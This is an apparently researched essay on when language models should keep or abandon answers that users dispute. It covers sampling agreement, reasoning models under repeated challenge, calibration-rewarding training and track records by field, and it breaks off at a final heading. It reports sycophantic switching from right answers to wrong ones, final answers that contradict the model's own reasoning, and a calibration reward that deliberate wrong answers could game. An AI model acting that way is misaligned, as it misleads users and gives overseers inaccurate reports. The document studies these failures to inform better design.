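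A model's uncertainty should affect whether it yields, as Bayes' rule implies. The entropy of its sampled answers shows when it switches but doesn't explain why. An uncertain model may still be switching to please the user, perhaps more easily because it has less knowledge to support its original answer.

Switching at zero entropy isn't necessarily sycophancy either, because the standard prompt only asked the model to consider an alternative, without saying that the user believed it. A better test would present the same suggestion once as the user's opinion and once as a third party's, as Atwell and colleagues did. Guo and colleagues did attribute the suggestion to the user in one version and to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists in another. Models generally yielded more to the experts, but this result is also ambiguous, because an expert's opinion is better evidence than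 an anonymous user's.

Zero entropy also doesn't mean that a model is certain, let alone right. A model that gives a different answer 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of giving its usual answer 100 times in a row.

The biggest gap in the experiment is that Guo and colleagues did not separate right first answers from wrong ones, on the grounds that a model doesn't have that information when it answers. But a norm for holding firm has to be judged by how often it preserves right answers, and the switching rates combine cases where the model gave up a right answer with cases where it swapped one wrong answer for another. Because the suggested option was always wrong, switching could never correct a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether yielding under uncertainty helps.

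The model also had no way to withdraw its answer without adopting the new one. A model torn between options A and B has reason to doubt both, but little reason to accept E, which the researchers had picked at random. When they instead suggested the wrong option that a model had chosen most often in the first stage, models yielded more. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, but it also makes models easiest to mislead with the mistakes they already tend to make.

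### Errors that repeat every time

The more serious problem for sampling is a wrong answer that never varies. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. An error counts as self-consistent if 15 random samples all mean the same as the answer the model gives with randomness turned off.

They tested how well several signals separate such errors from right answers, and did the same for errors that varied. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

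| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe, with a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The low score for semantic entropy follows partly from the definition of self-consistent errors. If entropy is computed from the same samples used to identify these errors, every error in the test has zero entropy. No right answer can have less, so the best possible result is a tie, and because ties count as half, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The definition doesn't determine how common these errors are. In Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Sampling would therefore miss a larger share of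 the bigger models' mistakes.

The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. This works because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen 2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent.

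A model may also contain information about its misconceptions that its repeated answers don't reveal. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes of 11 small models far outperformed semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and tied with it on standard questions. But the probes judged answers that the researchers supplied rather than the models' own, and probes trained on one set of questions did little better than chance on others.

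### High agreement on hard and easy questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's most common answer is correct when agreement among its samples is high. Models answered each question 50 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

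| Model | All questions: correct | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Correct with at least 80% agreement | Correct with less agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | about 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | about 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | about 38% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The larger model repeated its answers across samples more often than the smaller one but was no more accurate, so its consistency was weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

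The 48% figure has some weaknesses. It comes from runs that 53 members of a graduate course submitted, using their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact versions of the models. When Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the smaller model and was equally accurate. Some questions also seem to have wrong answer keys. And GPT-4.1, from 2025, mostly answered without reasoning first. But reasoning may not solve the problem, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that it makes a model's wrong answers coincide more often.

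A smaller check on three Claude models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports accuracies of 42% to 83% at high agreement, depending on the test. There is evidently no fixed level of agreement at which a model can safely hold firm.

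A second model's agreement isn't always independent support either. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of the questions they shared and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. This doesn't contradict the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because Ding looked only at questions both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options.

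Some agreement between repeated samples comes from the layout of the question. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. Varying a question can therefore reveal instability that repeating it exactly would miss.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeated and varied questions to test current models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four close variants, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI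 the Easiest Questions*.

Some fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The top five models also succeeded at least once on every family, so their failures were lapses on tasks they could do. Repeated questioning has a good chance of catching such lapses, but not the self-consistent errors on GPQA. The exam is weaker evidence about disputes over facts, however, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

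### When to sample and what it costs

Samples drawn after the user objects, with the whole conversation in the prompt, may agree only because they all repeat an answer the user suggested.

Sampling before the objection avoids this but wastes samples on answers that nobody disputes. A developer can instead wait for an objection and sample from the original question alone, much as Zhang and colleagues scored answers outside the conversation. This gives the same distribution of answers as sampling beforehand. If users dispute 110 of 1,000 answers, taking 16 samples for each disputed answer requires 1,760 samples, compared with 16,000 for sampling every answer in advance.

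If the user gives a reason for disagreeing, the developer can draw a second batch of samples with that reason in the prompt and compare it with the first. If the batches differ greatly, the reason is worth checking before the model relies on it.

The number of samples matters because a few can agree by luck. If a model gives its favourite answer 75% of the time, five samples will all give that answer 24% of the time, ten samples 6% and 16 samples 1%. Grouping free-form answers by meaning takes additional compute. In a simulation on Ding's samples, stopping once a consensus emerged reduced the number needed from 50 to about 20 with no increase in errors. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses less compute by estimating the entropy from the model's hidden states, but this estimate can't detect self-consistent errors any better than the entropy itself.

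### Why disagreement is the better guide

A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy when its samples agree and when they don't. If the samples nearly always agree, accuracy under agreement can't be much higher than overall accuracy, but accuracy under disagreement can be far lower. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the chance of a right answer rose only from 48% to 52% when agreement was high, but fell by about 13 percentage points when agreement was lower. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also found that GPT-4o agents were less accurate on tasks where their repeated runs differed more.

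Agreement is more reassuring on questions the model is good at. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5's first answers were right on 97.3% of 1,037 practice questions for the US law school admission test. Taking the most common of five answers raised this to 99.0%, correcting 18 errors and introducing none. All five answers agreed on 93% of the questions. Even if every remaining error was among these, about 99% of the unanimous answers were right.

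Suppose users are twice as likely to object to wrong answers as to right ones. After an objection, GPT-5's unanimous answers would still be right 98% of the time, but GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA would be right only 35% of the time. GPT-5 should therefore hold firm and GPT-4.1 should not, even though each model's samples largely agree with one another. Most of the difference comes from how accurate each model is on that kind of question.

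Disagreement is therefore a good reason to give up an answer or check it, but not to accept whatever the user proposes. In the example with 16 samples, a user might propose the answer that four of them gave. If the shares of 75% and 25% are accurate probabilities, and the user is right 70% of the time in such cases, the original answer is still slightly more likely, at 56%. The model should then look the answer up or say it is unsure. If the user proposes something that none of the 16 samples contained, the model has the same reason to doubt its first answer but much less reason to adopt the new one.

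## Reasoning models under repeated challenge

Many of the models in the earlier experiments answered immediately. A reasoning model writes out its working before answering, which could give it better grounds for confidence than fluency or familiarity, and something to check when a user objects. Reasoning models tend to keep correct answers under challenge more often than an older chatbot. But GPT-5.1's confidence barely indicated which of its answers were correct, and in about half the cases where another model gave up a correct answer, its written reasoning still supported that answer.

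### Whether reasoning improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Greater accuracy doesn't explain this. On one trivia set, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the non-reasoning version (57% against 64%), but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.64.

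The researchers also interrupted a model partway through its reasoning to see how its confidence changed. On a question whose answer was Cleisthenes, its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. In general, calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when the researchers removed the backtracking and the search for alternatives.

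Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that the benefit depends on the task. Both papers tested Qwen 2.5 32B and a version of it that had learned from the reasoning of a stronger model. The TriviaQA figures below come from Yoon and colleagues and the others from Zeng and colleagues:

| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning |
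|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | 10% | 66% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 39% | 63% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 72% | 73% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 5% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Reasoning seems to help when a model can work out the answer or check it against related facts. It can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it may produce an argument for a guess. The reasoning version also declined only 76 questions across SimpleQA and a second factual test, while the ordinary version declined 2,492. ECE on those tests covers only attempted questions, so the reasoning version's score includes many that the ordinary version skipped. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than its ordinary counterpart, so reasoning may harm calibration only in smaller models.

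Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice!*, seem to directly contradict Yoon and colleagues. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists label their confidence in each finding from low to very high, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess the labels without seeing them. The model overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% when its reasoning limit was 0 tokens and by 21% when the limit was 384.

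But this experiment measured how well the model could judge other people's confidence. A model might guess "high" where the IPCC wrote "medium" and still be calibrated about its own guesses, if it gave such guesses a 40% chance of being right and they were right 40% of the time. So both results can be true, and Yoon and colleagues' result is more relevant to whether a model should defend its answer.

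How confidence is measured also matters. Yoon and colleagues used stated confidence, but *ThinkJev* (2026) looks at raw token probabilities and reports that longer reasoning makes them more overconfident. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 62% of test questions without reasoning and 83% with it, but its raw confidence grew faster than its accuracy. A standard correction divides the model's scores for the options by a number called the temperature, chosen to make confidence match accuracy. The temperature needed was 1.6 without reasoning and 4.1 after full reasoning. For a choice between two options, a raw confidence of 99.9% would then mean about 99% without reasoning but only about 85% after full reasoning. If a developer fitted the temperature to short answers and applied it to long ones, the corrected confidence would be far too high.

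With reasoning on, the remaining errors also become harder to detect. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models, so nothing else differed. On 500 maths problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 49% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning on, up from 30% with it off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but less likely to be right with it on.

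The doubts a model expresses in its reasoning aren't a reliable warning of a wrong answer either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and found that training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often. These acknowledgements often had no relation to whether the answer was right, and sometimes had a negative one.

### Eight objections to right answers

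In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, which Tran cites, just asking "Are you sure?" made chatbots change their answers and lowered their accuracy. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models a longer version of this test. Each model answered 700 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. Whenever its first answer was right, the researchers challenged it eight times, in random order. They asked whether it was sure, disagreed, insulted it, said they felt misled, claimed to be experts, claimed most people disagreed, and twice named a wrong option, once as their own opinion and once as if the model had already chosen it.

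The table shows five of the nine models and GPT-4o, the older model used as the baseline. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | First answers right | Right across the eight objections | Right answers changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 98.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 98.9% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 96.5% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 89.9% | 40% |
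| Claude 4.5 | 95% | 86.3% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91.3% | not given |

Li and colleagues report that eight of the nine models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o. That count is based on a score that gives each round less than half the weight of the one before, so correct answers in all the later rounds can't make up for an early lapse. On plain accuracy across the eight rounds, only seven beat GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 had the best first answers but was the least steady, although it usually returned to the right answer later. In one example, it correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus after hearing that most people disagreed.

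Naming a wrong option was the most or second most effective objection against every model, which fits Tran's finding that the answer a user supplies accounts for most of the persuasive effect. Claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. This is slightly odd if the models were weighing evidence, since an expert's denial should count for more than an insult, although a model cannot check whether the user is an expert.

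The biggest limitation is that the researchers challenged only right answers. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score while keeping all its mistakes, and the researchers never challenged the 122 that GPT-5.1 made. So the test can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. Li and colleagues note that several models were more accurate under challenge than at first, and suggest that these models used the extra rounds to correct errors. But accuracy under challenge covers only questions that the model had first got right, so it includes no first-round errors to correct.

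Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't guarantee that a model will be steadier when challenged. *Certainty robustness* (2026) scores models by how much more confident they are in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13,795, and was also stable under challenge. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar scores, 8,543 and 7,876, but Claude was extremely prone to giving way when told outright that it was wrong. Later versions may not share this weakness. When Alnasser and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a flat correction made it keep its claims more often than usual. The commercial models in *Certainty robustness* date from late 2025, and newer ones may differ again.

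### Why showing a model its confidence didn't help

If confidence tracked correctness, reminding a model how confident it had been might help it keep its correct answers. Li and colleagues had already developed a method for this, Confidence-Aware Response Generation. It computes the token probability of each answer and inserts the number into the conversation before the model replies to the next objection. In their earlier work, the method made ordinary chatbots much more consistent.

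It did not help GPT-5.1. The model's confidence averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and its correlation with correctness was only 0.07. The AUROC was 0.57, barely better than chance. Li and colleagues describe this as a property of reasoning models in general, but the figures appear to come from GPT-5.1 alone. The researchers suggest that writing a long justification makes the model too certain of its answer. Because the confidence score is nearly always about 94%, it gives the model almost no information about which answers to defend.

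They then replaced the real confidence values with random ones:

| Inserted into the conversation | Accuracy across the eight objections |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.50% |
| Confidence in the whole response | 98.39% |
| Confidence in the answer only | 98.29% |
| Random values | 98.88% |

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the last row. First, the real confidence values hardly varied, so they couldn't identify the answers that needed support. Second, the real values gave more support to high-confidence answers, which the model was more likely to keep anyway. GPT-5.1 changed 9.3% of the right answers in its least confident third and 6.2% of those in its most confident third. Finally, seeing any confidence value may make a model less likely to change its answer, and random values spread that benefit evenly.

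But the last row probably needs no special explanation. The random values beat no intervention by 0.38 percentage points, or about 18 replies out of 4,600. Elsewhere in the same paper, GPT-5.1 scores 98.92% with no intervention, higher than with random values. The difference between the thirds amounts to about six questions and could easily be due to chance. The experiment does show that real confidence values brought no benefit to a model that already kept nearly all its right answers. A better test would use DeepSeek-R1, which had far more room to improve, and would challenge wrong answers as well.

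The AUROC matters more than the failed remedy for a norm that lets a model hold firm when its confidence is high. With a cut-off of 80% confidence, GPT-5.1 would defend nearly every answer, right or wrong. Its steadiness under challenge must therefore come from something other than a reliable sense of which answers to defend.

### Right reasoning with a wrong answer

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, the same researchers, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), examined the reasoning behind the changed answers. They challenged Qwen3-32B with a similar series of eight objections. Another copy of Qwen3-32B then read each piece of reasoning, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and identified the option it supported. In one case, the user responded to the model's answer about where tonsillar tissue is found with only "Are you sure?" The model's reasoning went through the options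 again and settled on C, the correct answer, but its reply gave D.

On the 700 questions from the nine-model study, Qwen3-32B gave up 12% of its right answers at some point. In 51% of those cases, its reasoning was still right when it first changed its answer. With reasoning switched off, it gave up 30% of its right answers, and the share of cases where its reasoning was still right was 13%. GPT-4o, as an independent judge, agreed with the reading of the reasoning in 86 of 100 such cases and found no clear conclusion in 13.

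Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between working and answer, but multiplying their percentages suggests that it prevented many more failures than it added. With reasoning, cases in which the answer went wrong and the working also went wrong or reached no clear conclusion fell from about 26% of initially right answers to 6%. Cases in which only the answer went wrong rose from about 4% to 6%.

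Some of the changes may be due to random sampling, which occasionally makes a model write a less likely letter. Just before the model wrote its letter, the right option was the most probable one in 84% of these cases, with an average probability of 0.82. But the changes were concentrated in rounds where the user had named a wrong option, which chance alone wouldn't explain. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar gap, and Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning as part of the reply, showed a much smaller one. The evidence from these two models is weaker because neither changed its answer more than 21 times on either set of questions.

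When a model's reasoning and answer disagree, it is safer to treat the disagreement as a warning than to take either one alone as the model's view. If the reasoning were the model's real view and the answer a polite concession, the model would have followed a steadfast norm in its reasoning and then misreported the result, a failure closer to dishonesty than to weak conviction. But the reasoning isn't a transparent record of belief, and if it fully determined the answer, the two couldn't disagree. The user usually acts on the answer, so a norm for holding firm has to apply to what the model finally tells the user.

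The experiment also does not show that the reasoning is generally more reliable than the final answer, because the researchers again challenged only correct answers. If they had challenged wrong answers, the model might have improved its answer while leaving a mistake in its reasoning.

When the model's reasoning and answer disagreed, Li and colleagues had it rewrite the answer to match the reasoning. On the same 700 questions, this changed 56% of the rewritten answers from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. After several objections, the reasoning contained both the right option and the user's wrong one, and the rewritten answer often used the wrong one. A developer could instead treat a mismatch between reasoning and answer as a signal to check the answer before the model replies.

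### Training that rewards calibration

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with its answer and changed the reward to:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model gets its highest average score, p², by stating a confidence of q = p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

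Without the first term, the reward would depend on calibration alone and would favour answers that are certain to be wrong, because a model can give such an answer zero confidence and be perfectly calibrated. The form of the penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.07 on average, while a deliberate error at zero confidence would score 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that this kind of gaming can occur on practical datasets.

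Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced ECE only to 0.34, so the reward helped far more than reflection did. On six other sets of questions, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement, but the remaining error is still too high to rely on the model to judge its own disputes with users.

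*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason the method falls short. In this kind of training, the model learns only from its own responses, and reasoning models rarely state low confidence. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many answers were wrong. After training with the reward from Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

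Their remedy is to first teach the model to use a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. After this training, the same reward produced an ECE of 0.18 instead of 0.31 on eight sets of general questions unlike the training data.

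Neither paper reports whether these gains persist when a user objects. They may not, because both methods trained confidence on first answers. Tran's probe, trained the same way, became less reliable later in the conversation, and Zhang and colleagues needed data from later turns to keep their calibrator accurate. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a different kind of training, rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, made its calibration worse, though not by a statistically significant amount.

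The reward itself would still favor the answer more likely to be right after an objection. Suppose the original answer now has a 47% chance of being right and the user's alternative has a 30% chance. Keeping the original and stating 47% confidence would earn an average reward of 0.22, while switching and stating 30% confidence would earn 0.09. If the chances were reversed, switching would earn more. The reward would discourage both stubbornness and needless surrender, provided that training included objections to right and wrong answers in realistic proportions. If training challenged only right answers, as the nine-model study did, the model would earn the most by never changing its answer and always stating 100% confidence.

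## Track records by domain as grounds for holding firm

GPT-5.1 was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so it couldn't use its confidence to decide which ones to defend. A developer could instead have a model rely on track records, holding firm in fields where similar models have been reliable in tests, regardless of how confident it is in the disputed answer. For example, if such models answer 97% of contract law questions and 70% of organic chemistry questions correctly, the model would keep a disputed answer about contracts and check one about chemistry.

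A track record is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. The 97% figure bears on how far to trust the model's opinion about a particular contract, not on whether that contract is valid. The model usually can't know this figure unless someone provides it, because developers measure a model's accuracy after training it.

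### The expected-reliability rule

*A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield, 2015) discusses a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that the plane's altitude can impair reasoning, and that pilots at this height get such calculations right only 50% of the time. Many people think the pilot should now be 50% confident, even if the calculation was correct, and 60% confident if the figure were 60%.

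White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, considers a general rule that your confidence in a conclusion should equal your expected reliability. If you are unsure how reliable you are, you average the possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that she is impaired and only 50% reliable, and a 50% chance that she is fine and 98% reliable. Under this rule, she should be 74% confident in her conclusion.

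Reliability here means a model's tendency to be right. A reliable model can still do badly on a test by chance, so a test score is only evidence of reliability, and a score on a few questions is weak evidence.

When you disagree with a peer, the rule gives the same result as the equal weight view. But if you had reason beforehand, such as a good record in the field, to think you were more likely to be right than the other person, you may favour your own view.

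### Keeping the estimate independent

The rule also needs a condition from the restaurant cases called Independence, under which the estimate of reliability can't rely on the reasoning in dispute. Without this condition, Schoenfield's pilot could use the doubtful calculation to conclude that there is enough fuel, and therefore that the calculation was right this time.

A benchmark record meets this condition easily, since someone else compiled it with an answer key before the dispute began. It is harder to say how much the agent must ignore. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, argues that you must set aside the support your evidence gives your answer, but may still use facts about your reasoning. You may consider that your friend is bad at sums involving sevens when the restaurant bill is full of them. You may also consider your initial confidence, as long as you treat it like an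 instrument reading. In one of Christensen's examples, a woman reaches 99% confidence after taking a drug that makes 30% of such conclusions wrong, and should end up about 70% confident.

Independence therefore requires only that a model interpret 95% confidence according to how often it has been right at that level of confidence in the past. The track-record proposal goes further and requires the model to ignore its confidence.

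### Objections to the rule

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object that White's rule treats good and bad reasoning alike. Two doctors, Anton and Anna, study the same evidence about whether a patient needs dose A or dose B. The evidence supports B. Anton concludes B, but Anna mistakenly concludes A. Both then learn that they may have eaten mushrooms that make doctors only 60% reliable. Under White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna 60% confident in A, and both are then fully rational, even though Anna misread the evidence.

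Sliwa and Horowitz propose that you should instead have 60% confidence in whichever answer the evidence actually favours. Under this revised rule, Anna is at fault, but Schoenfield replies that it abandons the reason for the original rule. If a thermometer is 50% reliable, we put 50% confidence in its reading, not in whatever the temperature really is. The revised rule is also hard to follow for someone who has just learned that they may be misreading the evidence. Yet Schoenfield agrees that the original rule makes it too easy to be rational, because almost any conclusion becomes rational once you match your confidence to your expected reliability.

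Schoenfield tentatively proposes treating the original rule as advice for reasoning and using a separate theory to determine which beliefs the evidence supports. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, goes further and argues that White's rule, the revised rule and even the right-reasons view are each correct in different contexts. White's rule suits someone deciding how to proceed from a judgment they have already made. Ye (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, defends a revised version of the rule at book length.

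The original rule is the useful one for a developer. If a model resembles Anton on 60% of questions and Anna on 40%, and nobody can tell during a dispute which one it resembles, 60% is the right confidence for all its answers. Anna did reason badly, but the 60% already accounts for how often the model reasons as she did.

In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) raises a more practical objection, arguing that the rule commits the base-rate fallacy. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at telling whether patients have a disease, both for those who have it and for those who don't, and 1 patient in 100 has it. Among 1,000 patients, the model will correctly identify 9 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly diagnose 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but only about 8% of its positive diagnoses are right. Bradley replies that base rates can be ignored in some cases, such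 as when both answers were equally likely to begin with. In other cases, the developer needs a record for each kind of answer as well as each kind of question.

### An atlas of 33 models

The broadest recent comparison of fields is Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*. In March and April 2026, Cacioli gave 33 models up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came in six groups of 250. The table shows how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in each group, averaged over the models:

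| Field | Average AUROC | Best field for | Worst field for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 models | 0 models |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly secure. When Cacioli repeatedly resampled the questions, applied and professional knowledge, which includes law, medicine and accounting, came first every time. Formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The order in the middle could be due to chance, and applied knowledge's lead over factual recall was not statistically significant.

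Cacioli suggests that professional questions often depend on a specific fact, so a model may have a clearer sign of whether it can answer correctly, whereas plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer on a formal problem. The study did not test this explanation.

The results for single models were much less reliable. Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves and compared its pattern across the six fields between the two halves. The median correlation was only 0.16. Models made a median of 20 errors per field, too few for a precise AUROC. GLM-5 seemed unusually good at judging its answers in the humanities, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it made only three errors there. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49, about chance, on natural science. Sampling error within that model doesn't explain the gap, but the gap is the widest of 33, and the widest gap in any large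 group is likely to be somewhat exaggerated.

A developer can therefore use the atlas for the general pattern but shouldn't use it to look up one model's best fields. The proposal to rely on "models of its kind" has an advantage here because pooling models provides enough errors to measure.

The atlas's ranking of fields also differs from a ranking by accuracy. Applied knowledge had the best AUROC but the lowest average accuracy, 83%, while the humanities had the highest accuracy, 92%. A model that relied on a field's accuracy and ignored its own confidence would hold firm more readily in the humanities. It would also ignore confidence in applied knowledge, where confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones.

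The signal-detection study *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026; corrected in July) also found science to be a weak field. It tested four small models on trivia questions and measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right could be removed by knowing the model's token probabilities. That share was lowest in science and technology for all four models. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 8% in science and technology and 28% in pop culture and entertainment. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the figures were 26% and 33%. The two studies' agreement is some evidence that the weakness in science isn't peculiar to one test or one confidence signal.

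### How far records differ between models

Even the leading models have very different records. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, defines the hallucination rate as how often a model guesses instead of declining on questions it can't answer correctly. In its autumn 2026 tests, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The table shows what these rates would mean if each model could answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. That number is invented, and the last column assumes that users are twice as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one:

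| Model | Hallucination rate | Given answers that are right | Right after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% | 93% |

If both models had equal knowledge, Gemini 4 Argon would have grounds for holding firm on nearly all its answers, and GPT-6.2 Astra on very few. But their knowledge may also differ. If GPT-6.2 Astra could answer 80 of the questions, 87% of its answers would be right before anyone objected. A developer needs both figures. "Models of its kind" must also include more than other leading models.

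### Combining the field's record with the users' record

An objection is also evidence, so the field's record has to be combined with the record of the users who object, by dividing the odds as before. The next table starts from the atlas's average accuracies and again assumes that users are twice as likely to dispute wrong answers. Since the atlas doesn't report accuracy at each level of confidence, the table divides each field's answers into a more confident 70% and a less confident 30%, with invented accuracies that reproduce the field's actual accuracy and AUROC:

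| Answers | Right before an objection | Right after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, all | 83% | 71% |
| Applied, more confident | 93% | 87% |
| Applied, less confident | 59% | 42% |
| Humanities, all | 92% | 86% |
| Humanities, more confident | 96% | 92% |
| Humanities, less confident | 83% | 71% |

Suppose the developer wants the model to keep a disputed answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. If the model considered only its track record in each field, it would defend every humanities answer and no applied ones. If it also considered its confidence in each answer, it would defend the more confident applied answers and stop defending the less confident humanities ones. A field's track record is therefore more useful for interpreting confidence than for replacing it.

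The users' record should come from the same field. If lawyers and doctors are disputing the applied answers, they might be ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. The more confident applied answers would then have only a 57% chance of being right, so the model should check them.

### Choosing the class of questions

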